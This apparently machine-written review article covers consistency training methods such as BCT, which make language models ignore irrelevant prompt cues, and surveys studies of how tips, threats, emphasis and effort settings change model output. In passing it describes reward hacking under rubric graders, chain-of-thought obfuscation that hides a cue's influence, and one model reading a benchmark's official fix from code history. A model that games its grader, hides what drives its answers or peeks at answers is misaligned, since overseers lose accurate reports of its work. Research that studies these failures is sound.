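# Consistency training that makes language model responses invariant to irrelevant prompt cues

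## Prompt cues, response effort and the idea of consistency training

Consistency training is a family of methods that teach a language model to behave similarly on related prompts, using the model's own behaviour on one of them as the target. Researchers have used it mainly against sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer towards an opinion the user has stated, and against jailbreaks, where special wording around a harmful request gets the model to comply. In a 2025 post on their paper *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the aim as a model that reacts as if the irrelevant part of the prompt were absent. The same methods might also correct a model that puts more effort into a request merely because someone typed it in capitals. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, so the case for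 it rests on inference from experiments with other kinds of prompt.

### One question, asked three ways

Take a piece of arithmetic. A child weighs 18 kg and takes 15 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight every 6 hours; how many milligrams is that in 24 hours? (The answer is 1,080.) A user could send this to a model in three forms:

- the question alone
- the question, then "THIS IS EXTREMELY IMPORTANT!!!"
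- the question, then "check every step"

A *cue* is any text or formatting in a prompt that can shift the response. It is *irrelevant* when it gives no valid reason for the shift. The capitals and exclamation marks are *emphasis cues*, as are urgency, praise, tips and threats, as long as they don't specify what work the task needs. "Check every step" and "Answer briefly" are *effort instructions*, which are legitimate requests about how much work to do. The question alone is the *clean prompt*, and the same question with a cue added is the *wrapped prompt*. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies multiple-choice questions, so it uses "cue" more narrowly to mean text that points to one option without valid evidence, such as "I believe the answer is B".

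*Response effort* is the work a model puts into a response. Researchers can measure it by counting tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), tool calls or checks, or by having a judge rate quality. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) counts tokens to compare the effects of promised money, guilt and encouragement. Token counts are easy to collect but hard to compare across models. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, the plainest form of effort instruction. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that raising this setting from medium to high makes GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning about six times longer. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, changing the setting alters the length by a factor of at most 1.5.

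### Stated stakes

A fourth form of the prompt follows the question with "this dose goes to a patient". Like the capitals, this sentence makes the request sound important, but it also helps the model judge whether its answer is worth checking. Suppose the model's first answer is wrong with probability *p*, a check catches a fraction *r* of the errors, an uncaught error does harm *L*, and the check takes effort *c*, measured on the same scale as *L*. The check is worth making when *p* × *r* × *L* is larger than *c*. If the question comes from a textbook, *L* is close to zero. If a nurse is about to measure out the drug, *L* is large enough to justify a second look at the multiplication and the units. The sentence about the patient therefore gives the model information about *L*, while a promised tip of $200 changes none of the four quantities.

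This distinction is less clear in practice. A model cannot verify that there is a patient, and anyone who has noticed that the sentence gets a more careful response can type it. Capitals are arguably weak evidence about *L*, since people tend to use them for things that matter to them. "My job depends on this" falls somewhere between the two. Real prompts also combine these kinds of cue. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested an exhortation that combined the importance of a competition with the need to perform well, so its effect on quality cannot be attributed to emphasis alone.

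*Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, draws a similar distinction. It rates "NEVER use ellipses" as less effective than an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and cannot pronounce them. The explanation gives the model information about the task, while the capitals only add emphasis. The guide also lists the effort setting and the complexity of the query as the two factors that determine how much current Claude models think. It does not list emphasis, but a description of the intended design does not establish that emphasis has no influence.

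### How reward could attach effort to emphasis

Two kinds of training shape how much work a chat model does. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make target responses to given prompts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses instead of being given targets, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more probable. In this setting, researchers call the model a *policy*, a rule that maps prompts to responses. Many models write a *chain of thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before the final answer, and reinforcement learning can lengthen or shorten both the reasoning and the answer.

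A model may learn to spend more effort because a prompt is emphatic, whatever the task requires. This hypothesised *emphasis-effort shortcut* could arise if graders reward longer work on some training tasks and emphatic prompts are more common on those tasks. The model could then get most of the reward by responding to the emphasis, without learning to recognise which tasks need the work.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentive. Suppose long work earns a reward of 1 on tasks that need it and 0 on tasks that do not, minus an effort penalty of 0.3 in both cases. Half of the prompts are emphatic, and long work is needed for 90% of the emphatic prompts and 10% of the plain ones. A policy that recognises need perfectly earns 0.35 per prompt on average. A shortcut policy that works long exactly when the prompt is emphatic earns 0.30, or 86% of the maximum, which leaves little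 extra reward to push training towards the better rule. Working long on every prompt earns 0.20. Without the effort penalty, working long on every prompt would earn 0.50 and the shortcut 0.45, so a fully trained policy would ignore the emphasis.

Training may stop well before that point, and a reward for the final answer alone does little to correct a bad habit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, make this argument about agents that call tools. An agent can run a needless web search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so it loses no reward. Their definition of the fault carries over well. Write *x* for the features of the prompt that matter to the task, *a* for the irrelevant attribute and *T* for the tool. The policy π has a spurious correlation when

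$$\pi(T \mid x, a) \gg \pi(T \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{success} \mid x, T) \le P(\text{success} \mid x, \text{not } T).$$

In the tool-use shortcut, an attribute makes the tool call much more likely, but the call does not help. The analogous shortcut for effort would be that emphasis raises the expected amount of work on a given task without raising the chance of a good response. If the model is careless on a task by default, emphasis could improve the answer, so a test for the shortcut needs tasks on which the response without emphasis is already good enough. Yang and colleagues produced such a shortcut for tools in a synthetic setting, but applying their result to effort is an extrapolation.

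The evidence for the first of the two suppositions is fairly good, with exceptions. Much of it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the grader is a reward model fitted to people's preferences between responses. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Singhal and colleagues that a reward based only on length reproduces most of the improvement this kind of training brings over supervised fine-tuning. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard method roughly doubled the average response length of the model Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A modified reward raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with responses of 1,178 tokens, so a large gain did not require the extra length.

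Graders that use a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria, create a related pressure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the gains from training with such graders were concentrated in completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Judges without the rubric preferred the model from before the training. But rewarding completeness is different from rewarding length. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that all six judges gave longer answers to the same question higher scores, because those answers covered more criteria. Yet answer sheets of about 520 characters per answer and sheets of about 230 received nearly the same average score. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a rubric-based reward cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364. The first supposition therefore holds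 for only some graders.

The second assumption, that emphatic prompts and well-rewarded effort occur together in training, is the speculative one. Developers do write emphatic prompts, and Anthropic's guide tells them to tone down wording such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may call tools too readily in response. But this does not show what the training data contained.

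There is a second route, through the grader itself. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, so that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Suppose annotators preferred long answers to hard questions, and the hard questions often arrived in urgent wording. "Long is better when the task is hard" and "long is better when the prompt is urgent" would then fit the data about equally well. Optimisation can amplify a small mistake of this kind. In the usual setup, which penalises the policy for drifting from its starting point, the best policy is

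$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where π_ref is the starting model, *R* the learned reward and β the strength of the penalty on drift. With β at 0.02, a bonus of 0.05 for the longer of two responses multiplies its odds by about 12. If the reward model pays the bonus only on emphatic prompts, the policy lengthens its responses only there.

None of this determines the direction of the effect. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested used fewer tokens when the prompt expressed urgency. The models could well have learned that a hurried user wants a short answer.

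### The general form of consistency training

The obvious remedy, a flat penalty on length, also discourages work that the task needs. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with such a penalty. Its responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Consistency training instead penalises the difference in a quantity, such as length, between prompts, rather than its absolute amount.

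It has three ingredients: a set of related prompts, a reference, and a penalty for departing from the reference. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat a wide range of existing methods as instances of one scheme, in which a function scores a group of responses together instead of one at a time. For a clean prompt *x* and a wrapped prompt *x′*, a common version comes to

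$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\, D\big(b_{\text{ref}}(x),\, b_\theta(x')\big)\,\big].$$

Here *b* is some aspect of the model's behaviour, *D* measures the gap between two instances of it, *L* is an ordinary training loss and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The *reference behaviour* is what the model is trained to copy, usually the behaviour on the clean prompt. The ordinary loss is included because, as Pres and colleagues warn, a model can satisfy a consistency requirement in useless ways, for example with responses so cautious that they never contradict each other.

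The published methods differ mostly in what they choose for *b*. One works on the *residual stream*, a running vector of numbers to which each layer adds its output as the model processes a token. The values in this vector are the residual-stream activations. Another method works on attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token draws on earlier ones.

| Method | What it compares | How it closes the gap |
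|---|---|---|
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | Output tokens | Supervised fine-tuning on wrapped prompts, with the model's own clean-prompt responses as targets |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | Residual-stream activations | A penalty on the squared distance from the original model's activations on the clean prompt |
| Attention consistency training (AttCT) | Attention patterns over the question | A penalty on the mismatch between the two prompts |
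| Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) | How often a chosen behaviour occurs in sampled responses | Reinforcement learning that rewards equal frequency with and without the cue |

Irpan and colleagues illustrate BCT with a sum. The model answers "What is 2+2?" with "4". The trainer then prefixes the question with a claim that a maths expert usually answers 5, and fine-tunes the model to answer the longer prompt with its own earlier response. Because the targets come from the current model, they do not go stale as a fixed dataset written by an older model can.

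Nobody can list every irrelevant phrase, so to be useful, the training must also work on *held-out cues*, which are kinds of cues that were absent from training. Chains of thought raise a further problem, *obfuscation*, in which a model stops mentioning a cue that still influences its answer. Penalizing only the written text could cause this.

### An older technique and its condition

Consistency training predates chat models. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, used it to train classifiers when labels were scarce. Their method takes an unlabelled example, computes the model's prediction for it, makes an altered copy, and penalises the model when its prediction for the copy differs. The gradient flows only through the prediction for the copy, so the prediction for the original is a fixed target within each step. They altered text by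 back-translation, translating a sentence into French and back to get a paraphrase. With 20 labelled film reviews plus unlabelled ones, the method reached an error rate of 4.20% on the IMDb sentiment dataset, better than the previous best model, which had used 25,000 labelled reviews.

Xie and colleagues state that this is safe only if the altered example has the same true label as the original. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when flipped left to right, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Whether the label stays the same can also depend on the task. In topic classification, a few keywords carry much of the information. Xie and colleagues worried that back-translation gave too little control over which words were kept, so for this task they replaced only uninformative words instead.

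In consistency training for language models, the same condition becomes an assumption that a human has already decided which differences between prompts are irrelevant, since the training does not discover this. Gupta and colleagues observe that ignoring the cue minimises the objective of all four methods in the table, even when the cue is right. Pres and colleagues consider the objection that the scheme only moves the difficulty from specifying good responses to specifying good constraints. They reply that judging whether two responses agree is often easier than writing the right response, and that language models can do much of the judging. This reply is persuasive for the sum with the misleading expert, but for effort, deciding which prompts should produce matching responses is harder than judging whether two responses match.

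Pres and colleagues supply terms for that decision. An *invariance* is a change to the input that should leave the output the same, while an *equivariance* is one that should produce a corresponding change in the output. The model's effort should be invariant to "THIS IS EXTREMELY IMPORTANT!!!" and equivariant to "check every step", which should lead to more checks than the plain question would. A model has *selectivity* if it ignores the irrelevant cue and still follows the instruction. Users often send the two together, however. "THIS DOSE GOES TO A PATIENT, CHECK EVERY STEP!!!" combines a fact about the stakes, an effort instruction and an emphasis cue, so the person who builds the training pairs has to remove the capitals and exclamation marks but keep the words.

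## How emphasis, incentives and effort requests change model output

Emphasis could make an answer more accurate, longer or more highly rated by readers. These effects can occur separately, since a model can write twice as much and still reach the same answer. Most experiments measure only one or two of them, and many of the wordings they test also include a request about how much work to do.

### Accuracy under tips and threats

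Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has claimed that models tend to do better if people threaten them. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* They compared plain questions with the same questions plus one of eight additions. Six of these were a single line, which said "This is very important to my career!", offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, or threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR. The other two were longer. One was an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed any of 100 trials, and the other was a story in which the model needs money for its mother's cancer treatment and can earn $1 billion. The test used the 198 PhD-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered each question 25 times under each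 of the nine conditions.

On GPQA, 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain question were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about two at the usual 5% threshold. On MMLU-Pro, 10 were significant. Almost all of these 15 differences came from two Gemini models, and some of the largest arose because the models replied to the email instead of answering the question. The biggest improvement was about 10 percentage points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro with the cancer story. That prompt also describes the model as an expert and includes the instruction to "accomplish the task fully", so the improvement cannot be attributed to money or distress alone.

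Accuracy on individual questions changed much more than average accuracy. It rose by up to 36 points on GPQA and fell by up to 35 on MMLU-Pro, and Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit from which prompt. Some of this variation is probably noise. If a model gets a question right half the time and the wording has no effect, 1 to 2% of comparisons with 25 trials per condition will still show a gap of 36 points or more, and the experiment contained thousands of comparisons.

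The test used five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. All are now old, and only o4-mini writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The test is therefore good evidence that tips and threats did not reliably help models of that period on hard multiple-choice questions, but it provides very little evidence about whether they make a current reasoning model work longer.

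Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, reached a similar result with the somewhat newer models Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They put a sentence expressing an emotion such as happiness, fear or anger before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero, though they varied more on questions about social situations. On medical questions, they also strengthened the wording from "I am angry" to "very angry" and "extremely angry", which added only a little to the effect. This is about the closest the accuracy experiments come to varying emphasis alone.

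Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. Its choices gave more reliable gains than any fixed choice, so some of the variation between questions may be predictable. The average effect of a fixed emotional sentence is still small.

### Tone, urgency and length

Prompt tone affects response length more than it affects accuracy. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) tested seven prefixes of similar length, from flattery to a threat, on 570 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy varied by no more than 3 points on any of the four models, while the shortest average response was 13% to 44% shorter than the longest, depending on the model.

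The prefixes differ in more than tone, however. The rude one begins "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", which is an effort instruction. Here are the average output tokens for four of the seven:

| Prefix | What it asks for | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | An answer | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | Help with the problem | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
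| Rude | An immediate answer with no extra text | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Threatening | An instant answer, on pain of deletion | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

The flattering and very polite prefixes contain no instructions about how much to write, and the average response lengths under the two differ by less than 4% on every model. Much of the variation in length across the seven prefixes may therefore come from the instructions inside them. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest responses under the threat, even though the threat demanded an instant answer. Perhaps the prospect of deletion had more effect than the demand for speed, but this is one wording on one model, and Flash Lite shows no such pattern.

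Urgency raises the same difficulty. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* compared a standard request for step-by-step reasoning with the same request plus a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now. Please give me the answer quickly!!!" With the added sentence, responses were on average 10.6% shorter on commonsense questions, 8.4% shorter on school mathematics and 5.5% shorter on GPQA. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point on the two easier sets, and on GPQA it rose for most of the six models, by as much as 4.2 points. All six were open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, such as Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B.

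The request for a quick answer is an effort instruction, so most of this shortening is appropriate. But the responses became shorter even though the sentence also has three exclamation marks and a pressuring tone. The effect of emphasis seems to depend on the instruction it accompanies, so a remedy based on the assumption that emphasis always adds work would be wrong for these prompts.

### An exhortation that improved writing

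The strongest positive result, on judged quality, comes from Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese, all framed as competition entries. In one comparison, half of the prompts ended with an exhortation. Three other models then judged the entries in pairs without seeing the exhortation.

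Judges preferred the entry written under the exhortation in 76.8% of decided pairs, averaged over the 28 combinations of model and task. The preference was statistically clear in 25 of the 28. It was strongest for essays, at 84.0%, and weakest for translation, at 61.8%. Zhou and Ackerman tested 2026-generation models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, but left out the most capable ones because of cost.

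The improvement cannot be attributed to emphasis alone, because the exhortation also demanded good performance. The paper does not print the exhortation, but an appendix calls it a "max-effort exhortation", and a model should write better when someone asks for its best work. The experiment does show that these models' ordinary entries were not the best they could write.

Some of the improvement came from length. Essays grew by about 17 words, abstracts by 14 and incident reports by 66, and the judges tended to favour longer entries. But translations became more fluent without a comparable change in length, and the essays' arguments were deeper even after adjusting for word count. All of the entries came from models with their reasoning mode off, so the comparison did not test whether the exhortation would lengthen a chain of thought.

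The main experiment in the paper replaced the exhortation with an incentive. Each model first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving people of a particular country, and Zhou and Ackerman fitted a ranking to its choices. They then told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, drawn from either the top or the bottom third of its ranking. Judges preferred the entries written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations showed a clear effect. These entries also did no better than ordinary entries, which the entries written with the exhortation had easily beaten.

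This null result is unlikely to come from insensitive measurement, because the same tasks and judges had detected the improvement from the exhortation to perform well. Offering the model something it had "preferred" did not improve its work, which agrees with the Wharton result on tips. Since raising the stated prize had no effect, the results also suggest that the exhortation worked through what it demanded of the writing. However, the prize was a reward for winning, and a model might still respond to a warning about the harm an error would cause.

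When a win would fund something harmful, the models' entries beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, so the models did not simply ignore consequences. When the prompt called the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled", its entries won 61.2% of the time, with a clear effect in 10 of the 28 combinations. Neither word specifies what work the task needs. Of all the comparisons in the paper, this is the closest to an irrelevant cue that raises quality, although "world-class" could be read as a request for a higher standard.

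### How developers train effort control

A model also needs to respond to legitimate requests about effort, and developers train it to do so. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes two usual methods. Both include an effort label, such as "Reasoning effort: low", in the training prompts, normally in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message). During reinforcement learning, the developer can penalize each token more when the label is low and less when it is high. Alternatively, supervised fine-tuning can pair each label with responses of the desired length.

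Thinking Machines Lab used the first method for Inkling, an open-weight model whose system message states effort as a number between 0 and 1. The lab has not published the exact reward, but Raschka infers a form like

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda(e)\,T,$$

where *e* is the requested effort, *T* the number of tokens and λ(*e*) a cost per token that falls as *e* rises.

One of these trained controls closely resembles an emphasis cue. DeepSeek V4's highest reasoning mode adds a system instruction that starts "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." According to Raschka, DeepSeek trained this mode with a longer context window and a smaller length penalty than the mode below it. The forceful wording is therefore intentionally linked to effort in this model, but the same line would not have the same effect in another model's prompt. Whether a phrase is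 an empty intensifier or a working control can thus depend on how the model was trained, and training a model to ignore all forceful language could damage a feature.

Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, show in more detail how such a control can arise. They took reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and appended a sentence to each mathematics problem: "Let's spend *r*% effort", with values from 20 to 100. For each prompt the model wrote 16 responses. A correct response earned a reward of 1 only if its length ℓ satisfied

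$$\frac{\ell}{T_{\text{avg}}} < r, \qquad T_{\text{avg}} = 2.5 \times \text{the mean length of the correct responses},$$

with *r* written as a fraction. Every other response earned 0. Suppose the correct responses to a problem average 1,000 tokens. At 100% effort, a correct response must stay under 2,500 tokens to earn the reward. At 20%, it must stay under 500. A problem whose correct responses average 10,000 tokens gets limits ten times as large, so the user does not have to know in advance how hard the problem is. The average is recomputed as training goes on, which keeps up the pressure to find shorter solutions.

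Before training, the stated percentage made almost no difference to length. After training, the models generally used more tokens and were more accurate when given a higher percentage. They could also match the original models' accuracy on mathematics with chains of thought 1.9 to 3.7 times shorter. The trained models also responded to the percentage on law-school admission and general science questions, which were not in the training data, but their accuracy on GPQA and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was lower than before.

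Kleinman and colleagues then replaced the percentage with a promise of points. Their prompts for a 1.5-billion-parameter model said "We'll get 5 points for correctly answering the question", with the number varying from 1 to 5 and larger numbers allowing longer responses. After training, the model used more tokens and answered more accurately when the prompt offered more points. The wording resembles the tips that had no reliable effect in the Wharton test, but here reinforcement learning had tied it to effort. The number was a relevant cue in this experiment because it set how much length the reward allowed. Still, the result shows that a model can learn to adjust its effort to a phrase about incentives when doing so earns more reward in training.

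A model learns to vary its response length with the points only if the reward for doing so is large enough. In a variant, Kleinman and colleagues subtracted a length penalty that shrank as the points rose. With a small penalty, the model's responses became shorter overall, but it did not learn to vary their length with the points. With a penalty ten times larger, it learned to do so over a narrow range. Likewise, if emphasis is only weakly associated with the lengths that earn high reward, a model might not learn to vary its length with emphasis.

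### Asking a model to think hard

Ordinary words in a prompt still affect a model's output when the model has an effort setting. Raindrop's *Think harder* reports a test the company ran on its own in August 2026 with current models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The test used three easy math problems, including the number of arrangements of the letters in MISSISSIPPI. Raindrop added either "Think hard about this problem. Be thorough and check your work carefully." or "Keep your reasoning brief." to each problem, and varied the effort setting separately.

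| Model and setting | Measure | No added text | "Think hard" in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | Total tokens | 212 | 320 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | Reasoning tokens | 60 | 114 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Total tokens | 283 | 422 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Reasoning tokens | 144 | 210 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | Total tokens | 424 | 704 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | Reasoning tokens | 42 | 54 |

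Claude Opus 5 produced more total tokens at the low setting with the sentence (704) than at the high setting without it (662). The request for brevity usually reduced the token count. Both requests tended to have more effect in the user's message than in the system prompt.

Three easy problems are weak evidence for general claims, and no independent replication of the "think hard" result appears to have been published. The direction of the effect is plausible, and the differences are large. But the "think hard" sentence tells the model to be thorough and check its work, so the extra tokens are a response to a real instruction. They would count as waste only because the problems were too easy to need the checks. Raindrop did not test "THIS IS EXTREMELY IMPORTANT!!!", so its results don't show what effect that phrase would have.

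The evidence is stronger for the opposite request, to be concise. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tested such instructions on Qwen3-14B with 198 GPQA questions and 500 from MMLU-Pro. A prompt that asked for concision and announced a token limit shortened the reasoning by 12 to 17%. The size of the limit had almost no effect. When it rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length on GPQA rose only from 3,741 tokens to 3,925. The model seems to have responded to the general request for brevity but not to the specific limit. A separate instruction to reason concisely and put a usable answer first cut the median length on MMLU-Pro from 1,083 tokens to 679.

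A model can respond to wording about effort without responding precisely. Before further training, "answer briefly" and "use at most 500 tokens" may have nearly the same effect, which matters for any attempt to preserve legitimate control.

### Choosing a measure of effort

Total response length depends on the question as well as the wording, so using it to measure a cue's effect requires comparing the same question with and without the cue, at the same effort setting. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, found that essentially every model used more tokens on harder questions. If people write emphatically about hard problems, emphatic prompts in ordinary use will get longer responses even from a model that ignores emphasis.

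Measuring effort also requires counting everything the model produces. In Raindrop's test of Claude Opus 5 at low effort, "think hard" added 280 tokens, mostly in the visible answer and only 12 in the reasoning. The gap between reasoning tokens and total work can be even larger for agents, which call tools and read the results over many steps. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on mathematics, science questions, terminal tasks and software repairs. On tasks it could solve at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning switched off, against 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. Counting only reasoning tokens would have ranked the setting with reasoning off as the least effort.

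A higher effort setting can raise costs without improving the result. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues conclude that the setting acts as a fixed multiplier on computation, regardless of the task. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting barely changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic, and interprets it as an upper limit that easy questions never reach. The two studies used different models and tasks, and a setting has many more chances to add work in a long agent run than in a short arithmetic problem. Under either interpretation, measuring what the model did is more informative than relying on the setting's name.

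The number of checks a model makes is closer to what a user means by care. Sun and colleagues had a model label the steps in agents' records. On terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest effort settings, its average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3, so the extra checks did not change the outcome. Accuracy can also mislead. In one software benchmark, the code's history contained the official repair, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%.

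Measured accuracy also depends on when the model is stopped. Carlon and colleagues stopped OpenAI's gpt-oss models partway through high-effort reasoning, at the length where a low- or medium-effort run on the same question had finished. The finished lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the interrupted ones. High-effort runs that were allowed to finish could reach higher final accuracy. A cue that lengthens reasoning could therefore lower the score under a tight deadline and raise it without one.

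*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes a measure that does not depend on length. It is the share of tokens for which the model's next-token prediction keeps changing in the deeper layers instead of settling early. The measure could help distinguish padding from real computation, but it requires access to the model's internal activations, so outsiders cannot use it on models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude.

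The most informative measures of an emphasis cue's effect would be total tokens, tool calls and checks, together with the accuracy or judged quality of the result. The test should use questions the model already answers well without the cue, so that any extra work is probably wasted.

### What is established for current models

There is reasonable evidence that explicit requests about effort change the output of models released in the past year, and that a prompt that both stresses a task's importance and demands good performance improves their writing. There is much less evidence about emphasis alone. Anthropic warns developers to tone down emphatic instructions about tools, but gives no measurements of effort.

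*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measured whether emotional pressure made eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, change their answers. When a user only repeated a suggested answer over several turns, the models adopted it in 15.0% of cases. With emotional pressure they adopted it in 13.2%, and a comparison matched by model and question put the reduction at 3.2 points. Emotionally charged wording evidently does not always influence these models strongly, though a model could keep its answer and still spend longer on it.

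No published experiment appears to have tested whether a current model works harder when bare capitals, exclamation marks or a claim of importance are added to the same questions at a fixed effort setting. The emphasis-effort shortcut could therefore be common, confined to a few models or too small to matter. Anyone who wants to train it away would first have to show that their model has it.

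## Training GPT-3.5 to ignore a suggested answer

Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in a 2024 paper, revised in 2025, to address misleading chains of thought. A model given a wrong hint often reasons its way to the hinted option without mentioning the hint, so a person reading the reasoning cannot tell what produced the answer. BCT is meant to make the model reason as though the hint were absent. Irpan and colleagues, who later applied BCT to Gemini, credit Chua and colleagues with the method.

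The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 chat model much weaker than current ones, so the exact percentages may not carry over to newer models. Imran, Gupta and colleagues have since run BCT on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B with cues from the same dataset, in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026). The original paper is still worth reading closely because Chua and colleagues also checked whether the trained model had stopped following instructions.

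### Building a training pair

The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model a clean question and sample a response.
2. Insert a cue that favours a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model to produce the response from step 1 when it reads the prompt from step 2.

One of the printed examples asks for the date one week before 12 March 2002 and offers six options. On the clean prompt, GPT-3.5 works out today's date, subtracts seven days and picks D, 5 March. The wrapped prompt adds "If you ask me, my answer would be E", where E is 6 March. The training target for this prompt is still the reasoning that leads to D.

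Building such a pair doesn't require knowing the right answer, because the target is whatever the model wrote. On the training questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy with a chain of thought ranged from 91.1% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, to 58.6% on the harder BIG-Bench Hard, so BCT also trained the model to repeat many wrong answers. BCT is meant to remove the cue's influence, and it does so even if the model gives the same wrong answer with and without the cue.

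Write *x* for the clean prompt, *x′* for the wrapped prompt, θ₀ for the model's original weights and *y* for the sampled response, with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of supervised fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x).$$

Suppose the target is just the answer D, and the user's opinion has lowered the model's probability of writing D to 0.3. That token contributes −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the contribution drops to about 0.11. The loss has no separate term for the user's suggested answer, E, whose probability falls only because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one. When the target includes a chain of thought, most of the loss comes from the reasoning, since it has far more tokens than the answer.

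Averaged over the responses the original model might give, this loss equals

$$H\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big).$$

The first term is the entropy of the original model's responses, which training cannot change. The second measures how much the new model's distribution of responses to the wrapped prompt differs from the original model's distribution of responses to the clean one, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Xie and colleagues applied the same idea to classifiers, using class labels where BCT uses whole responses, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also describes BCT as an adaptation of their technique.

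Because the target is the whole response to the clean prompt, BCT trains the model to match that response's length and number of steps as well as its answer. This would be useful against an emphasis-effort shortcut, because the model should do as much work as it does on the clean prompt. Training on the whole response also discourages any mention of the cue, a side effect that later experiments measured.

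The training differed slightly from the formula because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not yet let users exclude the prompt from the loss. GPT-3.5 therefore also learned to predict the wrapped prompts, including the cues.

### Instructions inside the training prompts

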